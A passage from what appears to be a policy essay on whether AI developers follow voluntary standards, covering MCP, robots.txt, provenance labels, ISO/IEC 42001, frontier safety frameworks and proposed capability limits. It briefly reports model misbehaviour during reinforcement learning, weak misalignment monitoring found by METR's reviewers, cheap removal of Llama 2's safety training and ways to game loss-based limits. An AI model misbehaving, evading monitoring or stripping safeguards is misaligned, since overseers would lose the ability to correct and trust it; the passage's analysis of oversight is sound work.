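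Drafting records are more useful than similar wording for tracing the EU's influence on other governments' AI legislation, because they can show whether officials started from the EU's text or reached the same idea independently. Shared unusual details are also good evidence, since two governments might both decide to regulate AI in hiring but are unlikely to invent the same odd exception.

The best test of enforcement would be a final fine or order against a provider with no European office, assets or representative, a harder case than OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers could then track what the provider paid, whether it changed its product and whether Europeans could still use the product. They should count only fines that have survived appeal, because otherwise Ireland's record would look almost as bad as Greece's.

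## Do firms follow voluntary standards that cost them money?

Clearview AI ignored binding European decisions because no European regulator could collect the fines. Standards bodies cannot fine anyone, yet firms in many countries have adopted some voluntary standards within months. Those standards mostly help the firms that adopt them. Firms have a weaker record of following standards that protect outsiders at the firms' own expense.

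### Two games between firms

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains much of the difference. For example, an AI firm in Toronto and another in Seoul might decide separately whether to adopt a standard when no authority has power over both.

An interface standard would let two firms' products work together. Adopting it costs a firm 1, and the firm gets a benefit of 3 only if the other firm adopts it too. A safety standard costs each adopter 3. Each adoption gives both firms a benefit of 2, whether or not they adopt it themselves, because customers trust the whole industry more when there are fewer accidents.

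| Who adopts | Net gain from the interface standard | Net gain from the safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only the Toronto firm | Toronto −1, Seoul 0 | Toronto −1, Seoul 2 |
| Neither firm | 0 each | 0 each |

Once both firms use the interface, neither wants to drop it, because leaving would reduce its gain from 2 to 0. But they can also remain without it, because a firm that adopts alone loses 1. If the Toronto firm thinks the Seoul firm will adopt with probability *p*, it expects to gain 3*p* − 1 from adopting, so it should adopt when *p* is above one third. A credible announcement from the Seoul firm that it will adopt may be enough to persuade the Toronto firm to do the same.

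Each firm has a reason not to adopt the safety standard. If the Seoul firm adopts it, the Toronto firm gains 1 by adopting and 2 by refusing. If the Seoul firm refuses, the Toronto firm loses 1 by adopting and loses nothing by refusing. Refusing leaves either firm better off by 1 whatever the other does, so both refuse and gain nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had adopted.

A firm will adopt the standard if skipping it would bring a penalty worth more than 1, or lose it a sale worth more than 1 to a buyer who insists on the standard. Because the firm might escape detection, a penalty of 4 is enough only if inspectors catch more than a quarter of the firms that skip the standard. The penalty must also apply to both firms. If only Canada imposes one, the Toronto firm adopts and loses 1, while the Seoul firm gains 2 without adopting.

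Firms that face the same choice every year can sometimes keep to a safety standard without a penalty. If each of two firms would abandon the standard for good once the other did, a firm that cheats gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 1 every year. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the firm values next year's gain at less than half of this year's. But each firm must be able to see what the other is doing, which is difficult when safety work happens inside a company and harder with dozens of competitors.

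The table leaves out people who are harmed by unsafe AI but buy nothing from either firm. Counting them would raise the safety standard's value to society without giving either firm another reason to adopt it.

### How agent protocols spread

An AI agent uses other software, such as a calendar or a company database, to carry out tasks. Without a common protocol, developers may have to write a separate connection for every pair of AI application and tool. For ten applications and 100 tools, that could mean 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each application and tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

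The American developer Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. Its competitors had good reason to use it, because every tool that supported MCP could also work with their models. KrASIA's *As AI agents multiply, is MCP the protocol to watch?* lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that announced support, along with China's Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Alibaba Cloud's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a marketplace where customers pay to use tools through the protocol. Competing American and Chinese companies thus adopted the same interface without a treaty or a law.

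Adopters of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) might have worried that Anthropic would change it to suit itself. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced that the company was handing MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to the project's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Other agent protocols have also consolidated. In 2025 IBM merged its protocol for communication between agents into a competing one that Google had started.

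MCP has continued to grow. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found 16,548 servers, the programs that connect tools to AI applications, in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found 33,319 MCP-related software projects on GitHub after filtering out empty and apparently experimental ones. About 94% of them used the protocol to build something else rather than study or improve it.

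Listings and projects do not prove that anyone uses the tools. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) offers more direct evidence, reporting that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many requests to tools through MCP in August as in January. The foundation promotes MCP, and OpenAI was expanding the feature at the time, but growth that large is hard to dismiss as evidence of use.

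The interface game also predicts that firms will be slow to leave an old standard that still works. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers released a revision that removed the opening exchange between application and server. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 randomly selected servers in October and again in November. Of the servers whose version they could identify, 80% responded only to the old version in October and 73% in November.

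Upgrades account for most of that fall, but few servers upgraded. Wang and colleagues could compare 422 servers that had used only the old version in October. A month later, 27 of them had added the new one, and 16 of those belonged to a single domain. None of the 27 had dropped the old version, and the protocol's rules set no date for retiring it. An application that needs to reach most tools therefore still has to support both versions.

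Developers have been less consistent about MCP's security. A server with no login check still connects to every AI application, so its developer can skip the check and still benefit from the protocol. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers and flagged 9.6% as open to the network without authentication, though automated scans produce some false alarms. Kraishan also found that 4.2% of servers with more than one version had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same name. The protocol does not alert people who have already installed a server when this happens.

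Hosting companies can solve part of this problem for developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined 179 servers and found that 94.6% of those on commercial hosting platforms required a secure login at the platform's gateway. The sample is small, but it suggests that a few intermediaries can spread a safeguard to thousands of developers by making it the default.

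### Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Website owners can use a text file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages not to visit. The convention dates from 1994, and the IETF published it as a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Like other IETF standards, it is fully open, so it is a good test of how well an open standard works without enforcement.

Adding a rule to exclude crawlers costs a website almost nothing. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that 12.7% of leading sites excluded AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% excluded all crawlers. An AI developer that obeys these rules has to give up data that competitors may take anyway. RFC 9309, the standard for these rules, states that they do not control access to a site.

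This resembles the safety game. If all crawlers obeyed, websites would have less reason to put up barriers, and every developer would benefit from a more open web. But each developer can collect more data by disobeying while the others obey.

Kim, Bock and colleagues ran the most careful test so far in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university over 40 days in February and March 2025. On one busy site, they used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for about two weeks each, so they could compare how the same crawlers responded. On the other sites, they left robots.txt unchanged and recorded how often crawlers checked it.

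Across 130 crawlers that identified themselves, compliance with robots.txt fell as its rules became stricter. This is roughly what the safety game predicts, since a crawler that obeys a stricter rule collects less data. Crawlers for search-engine marketing obeyed most often and search-engine crawlers were among the worst, with AI assistants and collectors of AI training data in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked robots.txt.

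The experiment used only one site and ran each version of the rules at a different time, so an unrelated change in crawling could have affected the comparison. Some of the disobedient crawlers were impostors using a respectable crawler's name. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier small test of seven AI crawlers with a more encouraging result. Six had operators that had promised to obey robots.txt, and all six obeyed it. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler ignored the file. A public promise from a well-known company therefore seems to be some evidence that its crawler will obey, even if crawlers in general are less reliable.

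Commercial measurements also show partial compliance. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3% at the end of 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 had reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. These agents retrieve pages to answer users' questions, not to collect training data.

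The two figures do not show a trend, because one counts requests by all AI bots and the other covers a single type of agent in Europe. Individual agents also differ widely from the average. Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, notes that some agents broke the rules on about half of the sites that named them, while others did so on fewer than 15%. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt does not work, but its figures still suggest that AI bots obey it most of the time.

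Some of the dispute is about what robots.txt covers. Several developers argue that an agent fetching a page at a user's request is more like a web browser than a crawler, so the standard need not apply. Publishers reply that they lose the reader either way. A voluntary standard has no court to settle the disagreement, so each company can choose the interpretation that costs it less.

True compliance is probably lower than these measurements suggest, because they mostly cover bots that identify themselves. Digiday reports that many scrapers look just like human visitors. AI bots also visit more often than they used to. TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 50 human visits in the second quarter of 2025 and one for every 31 by the fourth, so even a steady rate of noncompliance would now affect more pages.

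Websites have responded by enforcing the rules themselves. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in a year. Sites would have avoided the cost of these defences if crawlers had generally obeyed the rules, and the defences also affect crawlers that do obey. Large publishers can afford such defences more easily than a local newspaper or a volunteer archive.

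Companies face some legal pressure to follow robots.txt, but not everywhere. In December 2025 an American federal judge dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt, because the file is only a request that crawlers stay away. In the EU, companies that sign the copyright chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose models promise to follow RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. But the AI Act requires every provider of these models to have a copyright policy, so a company that ignores website owners' wishes might have to defend itself to the European Commission.

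### Keeping and showing provenance labels

C2PA's standard lets an AI tool attach a signed record to a picture or video. The record identifies the tool and lists later edits. Viewers see it only if the AI company adds it, the maker of any editing software preserves it, and the social platform keeps and displays it.

Agreeing on a format for the label is an interface problem, and the main companies have largely solved it. Displaying the label is closer to the safety game, because a platform has to build and maintain the feature and may make popular videos less appealing, while much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have believed a fake.

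In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA data intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. That autumn Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested labelling with 516 posts on several big platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them correctly. Several of these platforms' owners belong to C2PA or had publicly promised to label AI content.

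Platforms could have improved since these audits, and the newspaper tested only one video. But the audits show that joining a standards body and supporting its format are poor evidence of what users will see. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to show provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and forbid them from knowingly removing it. Journalists could then repeat both tests in California and in a country without such a law to learn whether platforms extend the change to everyone.

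### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Nobody seems to publish an official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by country. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count, lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management), 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 96,709 for information security, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026) says accredited certification for the standard began only in 2024–2025 and calls the evidence of adoption "thin".

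A global database from IAF, the forum of accreditation bodies, could eventually provide a count, but it covers only accredited certificates, and any total could be misleading. The number of ISO 9001 certificates in the survey rose by 76% between 2023 and 2024, which probably reflects changes in reporting more than greater interest in quality management. A certificate may also cover anything from a single office to a worldwide business.

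Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic among the certificate holders and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". She attributes much of its appeal to nervous corporate customers, who want evidence that an outsider has examined how a supplier manages AI. For a firm that sells to banks and hospitals, losing a single contract could easily cost more than the audit.

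The audit involves real checks. KPMG, which sells the service, describes the usual process in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026). The company decides which systems, offices and activities the certificate will cover. Auditors examine its documents, then return to interview staff and test whether the controls work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

A certificate's meaning depends largely on the scope the company chooses. In April 2026, Auditdata, a Danish company that makes software for hearing clinics, obtained a certificate for its use of AI in developing, running and improving products, in consulting and in its internal processes. The certificate expressly does not permit the company to label its products as certified (Auditdata, 2026). A clinic would still need a separate test of any AI feature's accuracy.

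A certificate can still show that a company has considered some basic questions. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a certified company whose AI agent takes actions must at least have recorded that fact in its risk assessment. Investigators could use this record after an accident, when the company might otherwise deny knowing about the risk.

The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, reproduces a rule that bars certifiers from selling AI management or risk consulting to the companies they certify. This limits one conflict of interest, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier, so a lenient certifier may attract more business than a strict one.

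### What happened with chemicals and ISO 14001

Other industries have tested voluntary standards for longer. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Four years later the industry's main American association adopted the Responsible Care programme. Every member had to accept its principles on pollution, safety and relations with local communities. In its early years the programme did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel members for poor performance.

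In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical firms. Members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they reduced their pollution more slowly after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the improved reputation without improving its own conduct.

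Later research supports this conclusion for pollution but not for accidents. In two papers from 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for the differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

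One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, firms followed the parts of the standard that protected them and neglected the parts that mostly protected others. AI developers could similarly prevent embarrassing failures for paying customers but do less about discrimination against job applicants.

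ISO 14001, an environmental management standard similar in structure to ISO/IEC 42001, did better. Independent certifiers audit the firms that want a certificate. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities spent less time in violation of the law, even after allowing for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification.

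That result is encouraging, but it measures how well facilities obeyed an existing law. Regulators were already inspecting the facilities and could fine them, and the standard helped managers comply. The result does not show what ISO 14001 would achieve in a country with no pollution limits, which is closer to the situation of many countries on AI.

Reviews of the wider research are less favourable. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes in 2008 and found that participants did no better overall than firms that stayed out. Those that monitored themselves did particularly badly. In 2018, Olivier Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies of ISO 14001 and found mostly positive results, but many studies relied on managers' reports about their own companies. Research by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) helps explain the mixed record.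 They found that certified facilities performed no better than uncertified ones if they had applied the standard poorly.

### Audits, sanctions and buyers

The most obvious difference between the two programmes is that ISO 14001 required an outside audit and Responsible Care originally did not. An audit makes cheating riskier only if the auditor is willing to report bad results. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required some polluters to hire private auditors. The factories normally chose and paid these auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

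In one experiment, researchers and a state regulator assigned auditors to randomly selected factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied than auditors whom factories chose and paid. The factories with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution. The audits were compulsory, so the experiment provides little evidence about why firms join voluntary schemes. But it suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could be less reliable because companies currently pick and pay their auditors, even when those auditors sell no consulting.

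ISO 14001 also had the advantage that large buyers demanded it. Around 2000, Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to adopt environmental management systems in line with the standard. A parts maker in Mexico had to comply or risk losing their business, whatever Mexican law required. King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak later found that American facilities were more likely to seek certification when their potential customers were distant or foreign and could not easily inspect them. Auditors can issue certificates in any country, so these customers can rely on one instead of visiting, as long as they trust certificates from abroad.

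Buyers' interests sometimes overlap with the public's. A carmaker worried about scandals in its supply chain will care about a supplier's pollution, and an employer worried about discrimination lawsuits will care whether a recruitment tool is biased. If the buyer has no such worry, a certificate may become a formality that both buyer and seller are happy not to examine.

The effect of sanctions is harder to isolate. ISO 14001 facilities could lose their certificates, but they also had customers who wanted the certificate and regulators who could punish pollution. Responsible Care had no effective sanction of its own, although its members faced the same environmental laws and the threat of new ones. The comparison therefore supports combining outside checks with consequences, but it does not show how much each contributes or whether one would be enough.

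### An experiment for AI standards

A randomised trial could separate these effects. Researchers might recruit 400 firms that sell AI recruitment tools, from countries with and without AI laws, and give them all free copies of ISO/IEC 42001 and a published bias test. They would then divide the firms at random into four groups of 100:

| Group | Independent audit | Buyers' demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
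| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers would assign and pay the auditors, as in Gujarat. To create demand from buyers, several large employers would agree to consider tools from groups 3 and 4 only if the vendor stated that it followed the standard and passed the test. In group 4, the auditor would have to confirm the statement.

Two years later, the researchers would test every firm's product through an ordinary customer account, using invented applications that differ only in details such as sex or age. They should not count certificates or ask managers whether things had improved. With 100 firms in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60%.

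If groups 3 and 4 improved equally, a buyer's demand would be enough without an audit. If only group 4 improved, voluntary adoption would need both the demand and the audit. Comparing countries would also show whether either measure works without a law behind it, though the researchers would need more firms to be confident of that. The trial would be expensive, and it could not include the companies that develop the most advanced models, because there are too few to divide into groups.

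Researchers could study compliance with robots.txt much more cheaply. They could create hundreds of small websites in several countries, randomly assign them strict or lenient rules, and put a unique invented fact on each forbidden page. If an AI product later repeated the fact, somebody must have collected the page, even if the crawler's traffic had been disguised as a human visit. The researchers could then compare companies that signed the copyright chapter of the EU code with those that did not, and check old server logs to see whether the signatories already complied more before signing.

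## Voluntary standards and severe risks from the most capable AI

If one in ten makers of recruitment tools ignores a standard on bias, applicants who deal with the other nine still benefit. Frontier AI is a harder case because the harm from one developer's model could spread far beyond its customers and home country. Developers fear that their most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack hospitals and power grids, or could act against their developers' wishes in ways that nobody can stop. A shopkeeper in Nairobi who has never used AI therefore depends on every frontier developer to be careful, including any that ignores the standards the others follow.

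### The weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem on an imaginary island. Each citizen owns a wedge of land and decides how high to build the sea wall at its edge. The sea floods the whole island once it comes over the lowest wall, so building any other wall higher than that one adds no protection.

If ten AI developers in different countries each independently adopt a safeguard with probability 0.9, nine adopt it on average. The probability that all ten adopt it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one does not. For a 95% chance that all ten adopt it, each developer would have to adopt it with a probability of about 99.5%.

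Real developers watch one another and share some customers and legal obligations, so their decisions are linked. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of full adoption would rise to 90%, with a 10% chance that none would adopt. One developer's adoption can also make another less likely to adopt. A developer that has fallen behind may see its rivals' caution as a chance to catch up, much as a firm in the safety game gains most by refusing while the other adopts.

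A voluntary safeguard can still greatly reduce risk when one developer does not adopt it. Suppose each of ten developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year with the safeguard and a 5% chance without it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 40% if nobody adopts it, 13% if nine developers do and just under 10% if all ten do, so nine adopters provide most of the benefit. A single holdout matters much more when it can undo the others' work. If nine developers prevent their models from explaining how to make a virus more dangerous, but the tenth developer's model explains it to anyone who asks, the nine safeguards protect almost nobody.

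Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about his islanders because a citizen who builds a low wall floods his own house as well as his neighbors' houses. By contrast, a developer that releases a dangerous model earns all the revenue from it but bears only a small part of the worldwide harm.

### When anyone can download the model

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It gives up these powers if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set in training, because anyone can then run and change a copy. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 undoing the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2.

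Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither private standards nor one country's laws can control every copy. The developer may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and use every safeguard its industry recommends, but someone who downloads the weights in another country hasn't agreed to do the same. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the model and can prosecute people who misuse it on its territory, but it can't recall copies from computers abroad. The EU AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk cover open models, but they work only if the EU can enforce them against the developer, and they are most useful before release.

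Some safeguards remain part of a model wherever it is used. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of several small models. The models resisted long attempts to retrain them on that material, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A standard for filtering training data could therefore protect people in countries where nobody has heard of it, while a standard for monitoring customers could not. Each developer would still choose whether to follow it, and one capable model without the filter might be enough to cause the harm.

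### What developers promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more had joined by the following July. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so some may have had better security than they revealed.

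A more international group signed up to a set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

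By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the twelve against risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%.

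A company can also fail to follow its own framework. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Companies can rewrite their promises too. Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes criticism from Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who objected that the policy's third version abandoned Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to amend a policy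 written before anyone knew what later models would be like, but a foreign government can't rely on a promise the company is free to withdraw.

The latest American promises date from 29 September 2026, when six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

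### Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

The EU and California have both moved closer to legally requiring safety frameworks. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, evaluate their models and, in most cases, use independent evaluators. They also assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

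The same companies have not joined everything:

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published framework by December 2025 | EU code, as of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (US) | Signed | Yes | Signed the whole code |
| xAI (US) | Signed | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta (US) | Signed | Yes | Refused |
| Mistral AI (France) | Signed | No | Signed the whole code |
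| Naver (South Korea) | Signed | Yes | Not a signatory |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Signed | No | Not a signatory |
| DeepSeek (China) | Not a signatory | No | Not a signatory |

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The idea of a common pledge has therefore spread across borders more easily than the text of any single pledge.

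Meta still has to obey the Act and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Even developers that sign the code of practice get no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide. Researchers at the European Parliament note that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code instead.

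California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework. They must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but the law does not require any particular standard or level of safety. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

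A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin also objected that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on models it deploys only internally. Amodei again cited flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

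SB 53 has more influence abroad than most state laws because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, and anyone in the world can read the frameworks they publish. California would have much more trouble enforcing the law against a developer in Hangzhou, and Congress could override it.

### Checking a developer's own account of its risks

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning action on aims that their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and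 training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion will become less reassuring as its models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry in Brasília with only the public version could easily have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

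METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic offered better terms. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. It could still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. As a result, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

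Greater access produced a more pointed finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

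METR still needs a developer's consent to evaluate it. Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, volunteered for the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. A careless developer has little reason to volunteer, so this kind of checking is least likely to reach the developer that matters most under the weakest-link argument. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from unwilling companies, but only from those the Act covers.

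### A shared limit on capability

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked rival developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they had a better understanding of their models and better tools to monitor them. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that developers would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims.

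Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which could loosen as safety methods improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a score of roughly 0.99 and scored its latest models below 0.8. Since perplexity can't fall below 1, these scores must be logarithms.

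Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game as a basis for limits. Loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan feared that a limit on loss would push developers to use more reinforcement learning.

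OpenAI's figures support him on the first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI had made most of its progress in between after pretraining, and a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed that progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that laws based on the growth of pretraining faced a similar problem.

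More reinforcement learning could also make models less safe. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

A developer near the limit would want a worse score, and could get one without making a false statement. It could leave poetry and sports reports out of the training data, so that its model predicted ordinary text badly but remained excellent at science. It could also change how it divides text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 24, its average loss per token is 2 when the sentence is divided into twelve tokens, but 3 when it is divided into eight. An inspector could prevent both tricks by choosing the test text and averaging over characters instead of tokens, but someone would have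 to appoint the inspector.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. They had been more definite in 2023, in an OpenAI essay with their colleague Ilya Sutskever. *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an international authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, much as nuclear inspectors check nuclear facilities, and called for strong public oversight.

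Altman has presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to advance the White House accord, which only American companies signed. Developers elsewhere might join at first, because a limit that only the leaders are close to reaching would not yet restrict them and would give them time to catch up. Their signing would therefore be little evidence that they would comply until their own models approached the limit and each had to decide whether to stop.

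An inspector with access to a model could easily confirm its score by running it on a secret text. It is much harder to show that the developer has no better model that it has not declared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and an inspector could use such figures to look for a large undeclared training run. But the inspector would need them from every frontier developer, including those in China and California, and no private organisation can compel a developer to provide them.

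### What developers can do before legislators

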